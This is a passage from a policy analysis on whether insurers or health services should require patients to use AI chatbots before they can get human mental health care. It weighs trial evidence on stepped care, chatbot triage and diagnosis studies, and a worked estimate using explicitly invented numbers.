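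REEACT shows that offering patients software for depression did no detectable harm when they could still get human care. It is not evidence for the much stronger claim that software can safely come first. The patients had already seen a GP or were on a practice's records as depressed, and they could still see a doctor, take antidepressants or get a referral, even if they gave up on the software after one session. They saw their GPs about seven times in the following year, and roughly four in five took medication for depression.

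The trial's records show that 13% of the usual care group used the national talking therapy service over the year, compared with 5% of the Beating the Blues group and 7% of the MoodGYM group. Gilbody and colleagues describe service use as similar across the groups, and visits to counsellors differed slightly in the other direction. Still, GPs may have been slower to refer patients who already had a program, even though no rule required them to wait.

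Developers had published trials of both courses by 2004, and neither course could hold a conversation. A modern chatbot might keep more people engaged, but a payer would need new trials to know.

### Matching patients to treatment

*Stratified Care vs Stepped Care for Depression* (Delgadillo, Ali and colleagues, 2021) tested stepping directly in the talking therapy service, then called Improving Access to Psychological Therapies and now NHS Talking Therapies. The trial, known as StratCare, included 951 patients at four services in northern England in 2018 and 2019. It randomly assigned half of the clinicians who did the first assessments to follow the usual stepped care guidelines and half to use software. The software used each patient's symptoms, personality traits, employment and ethnicity to estimate her chance of recovery, and recommended sending patients with poor prospects straight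 to intensive therapy. The clinician interviewed the patient for about 40 minutes before using the software, and made the final decision with her.

In the stepped group, 78.5% of patients started on low-intensity treatment, compared with 50.9% in the matched group. The researchers counted a patient as recovered from depression if her score on a standard 27-point questionnaire fell by at least six points and ended below ten. By that measure, 45.1% of the stepped group and 52.3% of the matched group recovered. The matched group cost about £105 more per patient to treat.

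The software may have contributed less to the improvement than this suggests. Delgadillo and colleagues expected patients with complex problems to benefit most, but the clear gain was among the simpler cases. They acknowledge that the improvement may have come from giving more people intensive therapy, regardless of which patients received it. Either way, starting nearly everyone on the least intensive treatment seems to have kept some patients from recovering.

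A stepped system is supposed to move people up when the first step fails. In the stepped group, only 28 of the 289 patients who started low (just under 10%) went on to intensive therapy, though many more might have needed it. Among the patients with significant depression at the start, 163 did not recover, and only 107 people in the whole stepped group ever had intensive therapy. Even if none of those 107 recovered, at least 56 patients neither recovered nor tried intensive therapy. That is at least twice as many people as the service moved up, though some of them may have declined intensive therapy or felt well enough without it.

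Dropout was almost identical, at 30.7% in the stepped group and 30.6% in the matched group, and similar to the rate in other studies of the service. So the intensive treatment did not lead more people to drop out, even though it has longer waiting lists and the low step is shorter and easier to start. These figures come from four services before the pandemic, so national rates may be different today.

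### How each case handled failure

The table compares the rules for moving up to the next step. It includes Step-Dep, a Dutch depression prevention programme described in *Process evaluation of a stepped-care program to prevent depression in primary care*. Step-Dep offered patients with mild symptoms four steps: watchful waiting, guided self-help, problem-solving treatment and referral to their GP.

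| Case | What counted as failure | When someone checked | Who moved the patient up | How fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protocol AC | Persistent swelling, stalled improvement and poor vision | At visits from week 12 | The eye doctor, following the trial's rule | Once the eye met the rule |
| Humana | Minimal response, intolerance or an adverse event | Not reported | The doctor, with the plan's approval | Not reported |
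| REEACT | No definition | Researchers' questionnaire at four months | The patient, by returning to her GP | As soon as she could get an appointment |
| StratCare, stepped group | Continuing symptoms after low-intensity treatment | Questionnaire at every session | The service, if the patient agreed | Not reported, but waits for intensive therapy were longer |
| Step-Dep | A score of six or more on the depression questionnaire | Every three months | A practice nurse | Nine months to reach the GP step, unless she skipped a step |

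Step-Dep defined failure clearly, but its timetable was slow. Nine months may be acceptable for people who do not yet have major depression, and the nurse could skip steps. A severely depressed patient could be in danger on the same timetable if the nurse were not allowed to skip steps. In StratCare, patients filled in the questionnaire at every session, so the service could have spotted failure early, but few people moved up.

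### Conditions for a safe first step

Protocol AC suggests that a cheaper first step can be safe even when it fails most patients, provided it helps them in the meantime and they can recover what they lose by waiting. The bevacizumab group was behind in the first year but caught up by the second. A first step that fails most patients would be a poor choice in wet macular degeneration, where a sudden bleed can destroy sight permanently, or for the patients in Maine with bipolar disorder, many of whom stopped treatment instead of moving to another drug.

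Failure also has to be defined by something measurable, and someone who can change the treatment has to check for it. Protocol AC's patients came in every four weeks for injections anyway, so their doctors could measure their eyes and act on the result. REEACT's technicians tried to contact patients every week but reached each one only about three times on average. Their job was to get patients back to the software, even if they needed a different treatment.

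The next step needs enough capacity for everyone who fails the first. If 70% of patients will switch, as in Protocol AC, the payer has to budget for that many. A drug company can supply more aflibercept fairly quickly, but a health service can't train therapists as fast. A payer that introduces a first step because therapists are scarce will find this condition the hardest to meet.

REEACT suggests a different safeguard, leaving human care open throughout, so that patients don't depend on anyone else to notice that the first step has failed. This would probably protect them better than any switching rule, but it makes the first step optional, so a payer that wants a mandate is unlikely to accept it.

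The evidence for these conditions is thin. Only Protocol AC randomly compared a cheaper first step and a fixed switching rule with immediate use of the costlier treatment, and it covered only one disease and two drugs. It tested the drug, the monthly visits and the switching rule as a package, so nobody knows which parts a payer could safely relax. Humana's experience provides little evidence about health, and StratCare is better evidence of what goes wrong when few people move up than of what makes stepping safe. A cautious payer should treat the conditions as a minimum. It could learn more by randomly assigning clinics to allow a switch after either 6 or 12 weeks and measuring how patients fare, including those who stop attending.

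## Testing whether an AI system is good enough to come first

Bevacizumab was a safe first step in Protocol AC partly because patients' sight improved on it before any switch. Whether an AI system could be a safe first step depends on the job a payer gives it. It could sort patients by urgency, diagnose them, or treat them, and doing one well is weak evidence that it can do the others. Software that recognizes rare diseases, for example, may still be poor at telling a patient whether to go to hospital that night.

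| Job | What the AI decides | Main danger | Evidence a payer needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting | How soon a patient needs care, and where | Under-triage | How often real users reach the right care in time, counting those who quit partway |
| Diagnosis | What is wrong with her | A wrong answer that nobody checks | Accuracy among ordinary patients who describe their own symptoms, with follow-up until the true cause is clear |
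| Treatment | What to do about it | Getting worse, or giving up, before human care begins | A randomized trial against the care she would otherwise get, with the staffing the payer will really provide |

The German insurers' navigation tool would mainly sort patients. If a plan requires an AI visit before it covers a therapist, that visit could do any of the three jobs, and the plan should have to state which.

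Nearly all the models in the studies below have successors, so a poor score from 2024 or 2025 probably understates what current systems can do. But problems in how people use the software may persist from one model to the next.

### Sorting patients by urgency

The most widely reported result concerns ChatGPT Health, a consumer product that OpenAI launched in January 2026. In February, Ramaswamy and colleagues published what Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026) calls the first independent safety evaluation of the product, using 60 written patient scenarios. ChatGPT Health handled textbook emergencies such as stroke well but under-triaged 52% of the clear emergencies, according to Digital Health's *ChatGPT Health fails to flag over 50% of medical emergencies*. It also over-triaged 64.8% of the cases that people could have managed at home, according to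 *CARE-Bench* (2026), a paper on testing medical chatbots.

The 52% figure is weaker evidence than it seems. In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026), Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues examined the data that Ramaswamy's team released. The figure comes from only four scenarios, each in 16 versions that varied details such as the patient's race and gender. ChatGPT Health under-triaged 33 of the 64 versions, and 28 of those 33 were asthma attacks. A physician who reviewed cases for the replication did not agree that the asthma patient had to go straight to an emergency department.

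Fraile Navarro and colleagues then gave the original scenarios to six models available in early 2026, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They could not test ChatGPT Health itself. When the models had to choose one of four lettered options, as in the original test, they under-triaged the four emergencies 17% of the time. When the researchers rewrote the scenarios in a patient's language and let the models answer freely, the rate was 50%. It was 21% when the models had to answer the same rewritten scenarios with a single letter.

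Much of the 50% came from the scoring. A typical answer told the patient to be seen that day, and to go to the emergency department if her glucose or ketone readings were high. The scorers had to fit this advice into one of four categories, and they put it under "within 24–48 hours", which counted as a miss.

A payer would face the same difficulty, because a booking system also needs a category. If the software turns that advice into an appointment for the day after tomorrow, the patient loses the warning that made the advice safe. A payer should therefore test the whole product, including the part that converts answers into appointments, rather than rely on the underlying model's score.

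Psychiatric emergencies are a more relevant test for a rule that puts AI before therapists. In *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots*, Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues (2026) wrote 112 fictional cases and tested the chatbots on them, mostly in March 2026. The chatbots included GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They under-triaged 23 of 415 emergencies, or 5.5% (95% confidence interval 1.8% to 15.9%). In all 23, they recommended care within 24 to 48 hours, and never a week's wait or self-care.

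That is a respectable result, but a mandate would require many people to use the chatbot. Suppose 100,000 people must use it before they can see a therapist, and 1,000 of them are in a psychiatric emergency. At the study's error rate, the chatbot would tell about 55 of those 1,000 that they could wait a day or two. A fair comparison would also count the emergencies that a receptionist or a nurse on a phone line would miss, which the study did not measure.

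Of the chatbots' 786 errors, 763 were too cautious. Among cases that needed an assessment within a week, the chatbots were right only 19.6% of the time. When they were wrong, they usually rated the case as too urgent. (Clinicians find these judgments hard too, and two clinicians who rated the same case agreed 63% of the time.) Caution is the safer error for the patient. But a payer that requires AI because therapists are scarce gains little if the software marks most moderately urgent patients as urgent, since they will all need a clinician within two days.

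The chatbots also rated their own confidence as high in 95.6% of answers, including all 23 missed emergencies. A payer can't count on this kind of rating to pick out the cases a human should check.

Weilnhammer and colleagues gave each chatbot every relevant fact in a single message, with a median length of 564 words, but few people in a crisis would write a message that long and complete.

### When people use the model themselves

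Bean, Payne and colleagues, in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, tested what happens when ordinary people supply the facts. The study was published in February 2026, but its data are from August to October 2024. The researchers recruited 1,298 adults in the UK and asked them to imagine themselves in one or two of ten medical situations. Each person named the conditions that might be responsible and chose among five courses of action, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. The researchers randomly assigned people to use one of three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or whatever they would normally use at home, which for most meant an internet search or their own knowledge.

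When the models received the full written scenarios, they named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time and chose the right course of action 56.3% of the time. People using the same models named a relevant condition less than 34.5% of the time and chose the right action less than 44.2% of the time. They chose the right action about as often as the people without a chatbot, but named a relevant condition less often.

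Conversations with the models went wrong at two points, when people described their scenario and when they judged the models' suggestions. Given all the facts, the models could name a relevant condition in about 95% of scenarios. In conversations with people, they named one in only 66% to 73%, partly because people left things out. Of 30 conversations that Bean and colleagues sampled, 16 began with incomplete information, and the user added more in only seven of those. The models suggested an average of 2.2 possible conditions per conversation, about a third of them correct, so people had to decide which to believe. They named a relevant condition in their final answer in less than 35% of scenarios.

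Small differences in wording also mattered. Two people described a bleed around the brain in very similar terms. One got the correct advice to seek emergency care, and the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

A vendor might instead offer tests in which a second AI model plays the patient. When Bean and colleagues tried this, the simulated patients chose the right action 57.3% of the time, well above the rate for human participants, and their results only weakly predicted which scenarios real people would get wrong. Simulated patients can help find faults cheaply, but they don't replace a trial with people.

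Newer models may have narrowed the gap. A better model can ask about symptoms a patient forgot to mention. In the tests by Fraile Navarro and colleagues, 37% of the free answers included a direct question to the patient, with rates ranging from 17% for Claude Opus 4.6 to 52% for Gemini 3 Flash. It is less clear that a better model would make people believe the right suggestion.

A binding assessment would avoid the second problem by taking the decision away from the patient, but it would make the first problem worse. A patient who forgets to mention a symptom can still ignore an optional chatbot when its advice seems wrong. If the assessment were binding, she would need someone with the power to overrule it.

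Supporters of an AI step can fairly point out that people without a chatbot also chose badly. Participants in every group tended to underestimate how urgent their situation was. An optional tool that does no worse than an internet search may be worth offering for other reasons, such as convenience. Requiring everyone to use a tool is much harder to justify when, in the only randomized comparison here, it left people no better at deciding what care they needed. A payer that believes current models do better could repeat the experiment fairly cheaply, since Bean and colleagues paid participants £2.25 each.

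### Diagnosis from a case file

AI systems have their best results in diagnosis. On October 22, 2026, Microsoft published a study in Science of MAI-DxO, which coordinates several AI agents that question a simulated patient, order tests and debate the answer like a panel of doctors. It correctly diagnosed 83% of very hard cases from the New England Journal of Medicine, while generalist physicians who could use reference materials got 36% right, according to Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026). On more typical emergency cases, it scored 80% and the physicians 47%. Dmytro Syzov (2026) reports for the Ukrainian site InternetUA that the system did best when it ran on OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

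These are large differences. The evidence now contradicts one argument against an AI tier, that software cannot reason about a case as well as a general doctor.

The comparison was somewhat unfair to doctors, who in practice would refer most of the hardest cases to specialists or discuss them with a team. iNews24's *의사보다 낫네* (2026) ("better than a doctor"), a Korean news report, reports that there were 304 of these cases and that doctors without reference materials solved only 22% of them. But a patient's first contact is often with a single generalist, so the comparison is a more realistic test for an AI tier than it might seem.

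The simulated patient is the bigger problem. Each simulation is based on a case that clinicians have already investigated and written up, so the AI gets a clear answer when it asks about a symptom or orders a test. A real patient may misunderstand the question, forget when the pain began or be embarrassed to answer. An AI tier on a phone also can't feel an abdomen, and it can't order a blood test unless the payer lets it. A payer that cites the 83% figure but gives its software no access to tests is proposing a different system from the one Microsoft studied.

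Primary care would also have a different mix of cases. The journal publishes cases that have a diagnosis to find, usually a difficult one. Most people who contact a primary care service have something common, and many will get better without learning what it was. The skill with these patients is recognizing that nothing more is needed, which a high score on rare diseases doesn't measure. The simulation also didn't establish what would happen to patients' health, as EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) points out. Microsoft is working with Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston on a hospital study.

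In an earlier study, published in Science on April 30, 2026, researchers at Harvard Medical School and Beth Israel Deaconess tested o1-preview, a 2024 OpenAI model, on the records of real emergency patients. The model reached a correct or nearly correct diagnosis in 67% of cases, compared with 55% for physicians, according to Semafor's *AI outperforms doctors in ER diagnoses* (2026). Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026) reports that the hospital had already treated these patients. The model therefore worked from notes that staff had made after seeing the patient, which would not exist yet under an AI-first requirement.

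In another result from April 2026, Arya Rao and colleagues found that leading models were accurate at naming the final diagnosis but weaker at listing the possibilities a doctor considers early on, according to HealthDay's *Large language models perform poorly for differential diagnosis* (2026). This weakness matters for first contact because patients would use an AI tier at that early stage.

### Treatment by chatbot

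The best-known trial of generative AI as a treatment tested Therabot, a therapy chatbot built at Dartmouth College. Heinz, Mackin and colleagues published it in NEJM AI in March 2025 as *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment*. They randomly assigned 210 adults with symptoms of depression or anxiety, or at high risk of an eating disorder, to four weeks with the chatbot or to a waiting list.

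On a 27-point depression questionnaire, scores fell by 6.1 points in the chatbot group and 2.6 points on the waiting list after four weeks. After eight weeks the falls were 7.9 and 4.2 points. Anxiety and eating disorder symptoms also improved more with the chatbot. The 51% average reduction in depression symptoms often quoted in news coverage is measured against people's own scores at the start. The waiting list group improved by more than half as much as the chatbot group, so the chatbot's extra benefit at eight weeks was about 3.7 points.

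People used Therabot for more than six hours on average, whereas the typical REEACT patient completed only one or two sessions of the older software. This suggests that software that can hold a conversation keeps people engaged for longer, although the Therabot average may include many people who barely used it.

A waiting list is a weak comparison, since people who are told to wait may put off looking for other help. Still, the Therabot trial is fairly good evidence for offering a chatbot to patients who would otherwise go months without care. It did not test whether patients who could see a therapist next week would do as well with software first. A rule that applied to them would need a trial comparing the chatbot with prompt human therapy.

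Staff monitored the conversations and had to step in 15 times over safety concerns, such as suicidal thoughts, and 13 times to correct an inappropriate reply. At the same rate, a payer with 10,000 users would need about 2,600 interventions over a similar period. A current model would probably need fewer corrections, but some users would still have suicidal thoughts. Because the trial tested a monitored chatbot, a payer that drops the monitoring to save money can't rely on the result.

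*Perceived Support Is Not Psychological Change* (Mahat-Shamir, Payes and Kagan, August 2026), an opinion article, cites a meta-analysis in which chatbots modestly reduced symptoms of depression and anxiety. But it describes long-term data as limited and treats whether chatbots can bring about lasting change as an open question. It also lists signs that a chatbot is not enough: distress that grows despite repeated use, increasing reliance on the chatbot without any improvement in daily life, and expressions of risk, isolation or losing touch with reality. A payer could define failure by the first two signs and check for them with a short questionnaire every week or two.

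Tests with simulated distressed teenagers are less encouraging. For *The Ability of AI Therapy Bots to Set Limits With Distressed Adolescents* (2025), Clark, a psychiatry researcher at Boston University, posed as three troubled teenagers and asked ten chatbots to support six harmful or unwise plans. The bots included ChatGPT, Gemini, several therapy apps and the companion apps Replika and Nomi. The paper reports that they endorsed the plans in 19 of 60 cases, although its tables add up to 20.

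All ten bots opposed a manic boy's plan to try cocaine, and nine opposed taking a knife to school. But nine supported a depressed girl's wish to stay in her room for a month and speak only to her AI friends. Three supported her plan to join those friends "in eternity", apparently without recognizing a reference to suicide. The bots responded well when danger was explicit but badly when they had to infer it from the rest of the conversation.

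The two companion apps did especially badly, but no sensible payer would choose one as its first step. The four products sold as therapeutic support endorsed 6 of 24 plans, and the general-purpose products, ChatGPT and Gemini, endorsed 2 of 12. The numbers are too small for that difference to mean much, but a label such as "therapy" didn't guarantee better judgment.

Clark chose the bots himself, praised them during the conversations and pressed them to take a position, so his rate doesn't show how often they give bad advice in normal use. The bots also date from mid-2025 or earlier. The test would be easy to repeat on a current product, and a payer should do so before requiring anyone under 18 to use one.

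### People who did not choose the AI

Almost nobody in these studies had to use AI to get care. The table shows who used it and how much choice they had.

| Study | Models and date | Who used the AI | Did they choose it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bean and colleagues | GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+, 2024 | Paid volunteers acting out scenarios | They chose to join, but not which tool they got |
| Therabot trial | Therabot, published 2025 | Adults with symptoms who joined a trial | Yes, before random assignment |
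| Clark | Ten chatbots, published 2025 | The researcher | No patients |
| Weilnhammer and colleagues | 15 chatbots, mostly tested in March 2026 | No one | No patients |
| Fraile Navarro and colleagues | Mainly GPT-5, Claude 4.6 and Gemini 3 models, 2026 | No one | No patients |
| Microsoft AI | MAI-DxO, best with GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, published October 2026 | No one | No patients |

Random assignment doesn't solve this problem, because everyone in both groups of a trial has agreed to try the software. People who distrust it, or who can't type easily in English, mostly don't sign up.

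Data from products in everyday use have the same limitation. *Demographics, Clinical Content, Use Patterns, and Care-Seeking Intent* covers 116,890 sessions on Symptomate, a free symptom checker, from January to August 2025. Users came to the site on their own and could choose between a questionnaire and a conversational version. The researchers counted only completed sessions. That is reasonable for a free website, but under a mandate, a payer would most need to know about the people who quit halfway through.

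People who must use an AI may also answer it differently. Someone who wants to see a doctor has a reason to exaggerate if they know the software decides who gets an appointment, and this would fill urgent appointments with people who could wait. Others may type as little as possible to get it over with. One participant in Bean's study deliberately held back information to test the model. Trust also matters. In experiments covered by *Mapping applications and evaluations of LLM-enabled AI chatbots for health purposes*, a review, people said they were less likely to follow a chatbot's advice than a physician's. Most of that evidence is about what people say they would do, and they might act differently.

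Even a moderate difference between the AI's success rate with volunteers and its rate with everyone else could undo the case for a mandate. In the earlier example of a clinic with 150 applicants for 100 places a month, a mandate stopped the waiting list from growing only because the AI resolved a third of all cases. Suppose it resolves a third among the 60 people who would have volunteered but only a sixth among the other 90. It then resolves 20 cases in the first group and 15 in the second, which leaves 115 patients for 100 places, and the waiting list grows by 15 a month.

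The difference could also be smaller than this, or reversed. Some people avoid therapy software only because they have never tried it, and might do well if they were required to use it. People who seek out a chatbot may be more distressed than average because they have already tried and failed to find a therapist.

A payer could measure the difference by randomly giving some patients a free choice between the AI and a human, and randomly assigning the rest to one or the other. Comparing patients who chose the AI with those assigned to it, and patients who chose a human with those assigned to one, would show how much choice matters. The payer would have to follow everyone, including people who never opened the software, and record whether they got human care, went to an emergency department or were still ill six months later. Patients assigned to the AI would need a quick way out of it during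 the trial, and the number who used it would also be a useful result.

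## Comparing an AI step with a drug step

The case against AI-first rules is mostly an argument by analogy. Perlis warned in JAMA Psychiatry that chatbots could become "a new tier in the treatment approval process", according to excerpts in Forbes' *Policymakers And Lawmakers Eyeing The Use Of AI As A Requisite First-Line*. He found it easy to imagine an insurer refusing to authorize further treatment until a patient had tried to complete a full course of app-based therapy. The argument goes roughly like this:

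1. A payer saves money whenever a patient stops at the required first step, whether she has recovered or given up.
2. The payer applies one rule to patients with very different needs.
3. Each extra step loses some people who needed the next one.
4. Step therapy has these features, and many patients have ended up with no treatment under it.
5. An AI-first requirement has the same features, so it will probably have similar results.

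Nobody has shown that step therapy makes patients sicker on average, so the comparison can't show that an AI step would. Someone who accepts every premise should still expect an AI step to leave some people untreated, which is bad in itself.

### What the payer gains

If a course of therapy costs a payer $1,800 and the AI costs $50, the payer saves $1,750 whether the patient recovers with the AI or gives up. A drug plan still has to buy the cheaper drug, whereas an AI costs so little that the payer saves almost the whole price of human care.

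Insurers have acted on this incentive in mental health care before. Waldman (2024), in *How UnitedHealth’s Playbook for Limiting Mental Health Coverage Puts Countless Americans’ Treatment at Risk*, reports that UnitedHealth used an algorithm to identify patients it thought were getting too much therapy, and then limited their coverage. Three states found the practice illegal.

Supporters can reply that an insurer may later pay for the hospital stay of a patient who got no help, but the patient may have changed insurers by the time she is ill enough for hospital. They can also reply that a public service with a long queue doesn't keep the saving, because the freed hour goes to the next patient. This is a better point, and it makes the analogy weaker for a public service than for a private insurer. Neither point gives the payer much reason to look for the people who left.

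### One rule for everyone

An AI, unlike a drug, can adjust itself to the patient. It could send someone with severe symptoms to a therapist after five minutes and spend an hour with someone who is mainly lonely. If it did this well, a rule requiring AI first would treat people less uniformly than a fail-first drug rule does.

Supporters might add that severe cases don't always need to start with intensive care. *Impact of a progressive stepped care approach*, an observational study of an English talking therapy service, suggests that even people with severe symptoms may do better in a system where most patients start on the low step. But clinicians in such studies choose where each patient starts, and the randomized StratCare trial found that recovery was more common when fewer people started on the low step. I would not want to use the observational result to defend a mandate for severely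 ill patients.

Many patients will also have tried an AI already. Ryan McBain of the research organization RAND and colleagues found that 19.2% of Americans aged 12 to 21 had used chatbots for mental health advice in 2025, up from 13.1% a year earlier, according to Awesome Capital's *More Youths Report Using AI Chatbots* (2026). Of those users, 63.3% had not discussed it with anyone. A mandate could make patients repeat a step that has already failed, as happened to the arthritis patients who had to start again after changing insurers. Patients who had used a chatbot would have even less paperwork to prove that it had failed.

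### People lost between steps

*Stepped-care versus treatment as usual in panic disorder* (Kampman, van Balkom and colleagues, 2020) reports one of the few trials that compare a cheap first step with immediate therapy. The researchers randomly assigned 128 patients at four Dutch mental health centres to one of two groups. The 83 patients in the first group spent ten weeks on a self-help workbook, met a therapist for half an hour every two weeks, and could then have face-to-face CBT if they were still ill. The other 45 went straight to weekly CBT.

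In the workbook group, 40 people (42%) dropped out, 35 of them while still ill. In the direct group, 12 (20%) dropped out, nine of them while still ill. Almost half of the patients the workbook had not helped enough refused the next step. Recovery rates were 45% in the workbook group and 53% in the direct group. The difference was not statistically significant, but the trial was too small to rule out a large one.

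*The Efficacy and Cost-Effectiveness of Stepped Care Prevention and Treatment*, a systematic review, includes two prevention trials that also had higher attrition with stepped care than with usual care. The rates were 18.9% and 10.8% in a trial in residential homes, and 11.8% and 4.1% in one in primary care. Some of these people may have left the study but stayed in treatment. StratCare found almost no difference in dropout, so a first step doesn't always increase it.

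Nir Eyal, Paul Romain and Christopher Robertson reply in an article on "rationing through inconvenience" (The Hastings Center, 2018) that forms, queues and similar burdens can be a fair way to limit care, and sometimes a better one than copayments. Patients who expect to gain the most should be the most willing to put up with the burden, so those who give up may be the ones who needed the care least.

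This seems less likely for depression, since the illness a person needs help with can itself leave her unable to face a form or a chatbot. Carl Coleman explains in a review for Jotwell that the argument covers only burdens that steer people towards choices that are better for the health system as a whole, not those that exist to raise a payer's profits. Eyal and his coauthors also want regular checks on whether disadvantaged patients bear more of the burden, and suggest offering a choice of inconveniences, such as a long queue or a long form. Applied here, that would mean letting patients use the AI today or wait for a human, so the AI step would no longer be mandatory.

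### What an AI can do that a drug cannot

An AI answers immediately, at any hour, while a patient whose drug claim is rejected may wait days for a decision and weeks to learn whether the substitute works. But if the payer requires a full course of app-based therapy, as Perlis fears, the patient still waits months for her first appointment with a human.

Trying an AI is also inexpensive and has no physical side effects, and a useless session wastes an hour. It costs more if the payer also provides human monitoring like that in the Therabot trial.

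A failed first step could also make the next one less effective. In the Dutch trial, patients who moved on to CBT after the workbook improved more slowly than patients who went straight to CBT did in the later weeks of their therapy. Kampman and colleagues suggest that patients may find an approach less credible the second time if it has already failed them. The comparison is somewhat unfair because only patients who hadn't benefited from self-help reached the second step. Still, a payer whose chatbot delivers CBT should check how users do when they move on to CBT with a therapist.

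The biggest difference from step therapy is that an AI step might shorten waiting lists, whereas a patient who settles for a cheaper drug doesn't shorten anyone else's wait. Patients in the Dutch workbook group attended an average of 5.9 sessions, against 9.6 in the direct group. At those rates, 100 sessions would serve about 17 patients instead of 10, and about 7.6 would recover instead of 5.6. Part of the difference in sessions came from people dropping out, but among patients who completed treatment, the workbook group still used fewer (8.1 against 11.3).

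Shorter waits could keep people from leaving before treatment. Yardley, Davis and colleagues (2024), in *Data-Driven Exploration of National Health Service Talking Therapies Care Pathways*, traced patients through two English talking therapy services. At the larger one, 27.4% of those assigned to a treatment had their files closed before receiving it. Among patients on the list for intensive therapy, those who left had waited a median of 41.9 weeks, compared with 34 weeks for those who started it. The long waits may have led them to leave, or staff may have been slow to close their files.

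Finally, software can record failure as it happens. It can record symptoms at every session and detect when a patient stops logging in, while a pharmacy record shows only that she stopped collecting a drug. This is less of an advantage over human therapy in England, where services routinely measure symptoms at every session, as *Transforming the Effectiveness and Equity of a Psychological Therapy Service* describes.

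The record matters only if somebody acts on it. In *Incorporating a Stepped Care Approach Into Internet-Based Cognitive Behavioral Therapy for Depression*, a small Canadian trial, one group got extra help as needed, most often a phone call. Of the 28 people in that group who started the online course, 15 finished it, compared with 9 of 28 in the control group. The difference could be due to chance, but it suggests that monitoring works partly by bringing in a human.

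### No clinician to ask

The differences so far mostly favour the AI step, but one favours the drug step and affects nearly every safeguard a payer might copy from step therapy.

When a plan refuses the migraine drug, the neurologist can describe the case in the terms of the plan's criteria. If the patient gets worse during the trial, the neurologist can see it and ask again. In an exception process, the payer relies largely on what the prescriber already knows.

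A 24-year-old woman who has been depressed for months, has hardly slept this week and suddenly feels wonderful may be entering a manic episode. If her plan requires an AI visit before it covers a psychiatrist, but exempts people with bipolar disorder, she can't claim the exemption because she has no diagnosis and won't get one until she sees the psychiatrist. She may not mention the sleepless nights, since they don't feel like a problem to her.

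An exemption that depends on a diagnosis protects people who are already in care but misses those who are ill for the first time. Requiring a doctor's letter has the same effect, because it favors people who have a regular doctor. The plan could let patients exempt themselves, which works for facts they know, such as an earlier suicide attempt, but not for conditions they don't recognize. The AI could also decide who is exempt, but then patients could skip the AI step only if the AI exempted them.

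An AI step also makes responsibility unclear. While a patient tries the required drug, the neurologist is still looking after them. The Forbes column asks whether the AI's maker or the insurer relying on it would be responsible if the AI screened out someone who needed a therapist.

Supporters can fairly reply that many people already seek therapy without a doctor's referral. At the two services that Yardley and colleagues studied, 94% and 78% of patients referred themselves. But those who stayed in the process had an assessment before the service assigned them to a treatment. AI-first rules create the problem of a missing clinician because the AI replaces that assessment, not because patients refer themselves.

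A second reply is that the AI can produce a better record than most patients could, and could even file the exception request for them. That would help a patient who describes her symptoms well. Some companies also promise human backup. ClearHealthCosts (2026) reports that Talkspace says a clinician can step in if a conversation with its new chatbot turns too negative. That safeguard might miss a patient with mania who sounds cheerful.

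The payer could also supply the clinician. A 40-minute assessment, as in StratCare, would take about 6,700 hours for 10,000 patients, or roughly four clinicians working full time for a year. This would solve much of the problem, but patients would then see a human first, and the rule would be ordinary stepped care with an AI on the lower step.

### A worked estimate

The opposing effects can be put into one calculation. All the numbers here are invented, and serve only to show which ones matter.

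Suppose 10,000 people seek therapy and the payer requires all but 10% of them to use an AI first. Of the 9,000 who must use it, the AI helps 40% (3,600) enough that they need nothing more. Of the 5,400 it doesn't help, 20% (1,080) give up. The 1,000 exempt patients join the ordinary waiting list, where 15% (150) give up. In total, 1,230 people give up without help. With no AI step, all 10,000 would join the waiting list and 1,500 would give up, 270 more than under the mandate.

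That lead is fragile, because it disappears if 25% of the people the AI doesn't help give up, rather than 20%. At 25%, 1,350 people give up, and adding the 150 exempt patients makes 1,500.

The 20% also has to include everyone who gives up later, while waiting for a therapist. Suppose instead that 20% leave as soon as the AI fails them, and the remaining 4,320 join the waiting list. If 15% of those also give up, that adds 648 people and brings the total who give up to 1,878. But the list would be shorter, with 5,320 people instead of 10,000. If the share giving up while waiting fell in proportion, to about 8%, the total would be about 1,505, almost the same as without the AI.

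Under the original assumptions, cutting the share of people who give up after the AI fails by one percentage point keeps 54 more people from going without care, compared with only 18 for a one-point increase in the share the AI helps. A payer that wants to reduce the number going without care may therefore gain more from a better handover to humans than from a better model.

The calculation is misleading about exemptions because it assumes that the AI would help exempt patients as often as anyone else, when they are exempted because it probably wouldn't. As a result, exemptions appear to make patients more likely to give up, with 15% of exempt patients doing so, compared with 12% of everyone sent to the AI.

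Missed emergencies need a separate count, both with and without the AI step, because they would add little to the total of 1,230 even though one of them might be fatal. If 1% of the 9,000 people sent to the AI are in a psychiatric emergency, that is 90 people. Weilnhammer and colleagues found a 5.5% error rate in written cases. At that rate, the AI would tell about five of the 90 that they could wait, though the study's margin of error allows for two to 14.

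### The same AI as an option

Suppose the payer offers the same AI but doesn't require anyone to use it. Say 4,000 people choose to try it and keep their places on the waiting list while they do. None of them would have been exempt from a requirement to use it. The AI helps 1,600 of them, and the other 2,400 stay on the list. Of those 2,400, 15% give up (360 people), as do 15% of the 6,000 who never tried the AI (900 people).

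| Outcome for 10,000 people (invented numbers) | No AI step | AI required | AI optional |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use the AI | 0 | 9,000 | 4,000 |
| Need nothing more after the AI | 0 | 3,600 | 1,600 |
| Give up without help | 1,500 | 1,230 | 1,260 |
| Go on to human care | 8,500 | 5,170 | 7,140 |

The mandate and the option differ by only 30 people in how many give up. The mandate does better if optional users also give up at a rate of 20% when the AI fails them, which would raise the option's total to 1,380. It does worse if the AI helps fewer of the 5,000 people who wouldn't have chosen it. If it helps only 30% of them, the mandate's total rises to 1,330. The two totals are equal at 37%, so the option would do better even if the AI helped these people only slightly less often than volunteers.

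The mandate's clearer advantage is that it sends 1,970 fewer people on to human care, which matters most where therapists are scarce.

### Replacing the invented numbers

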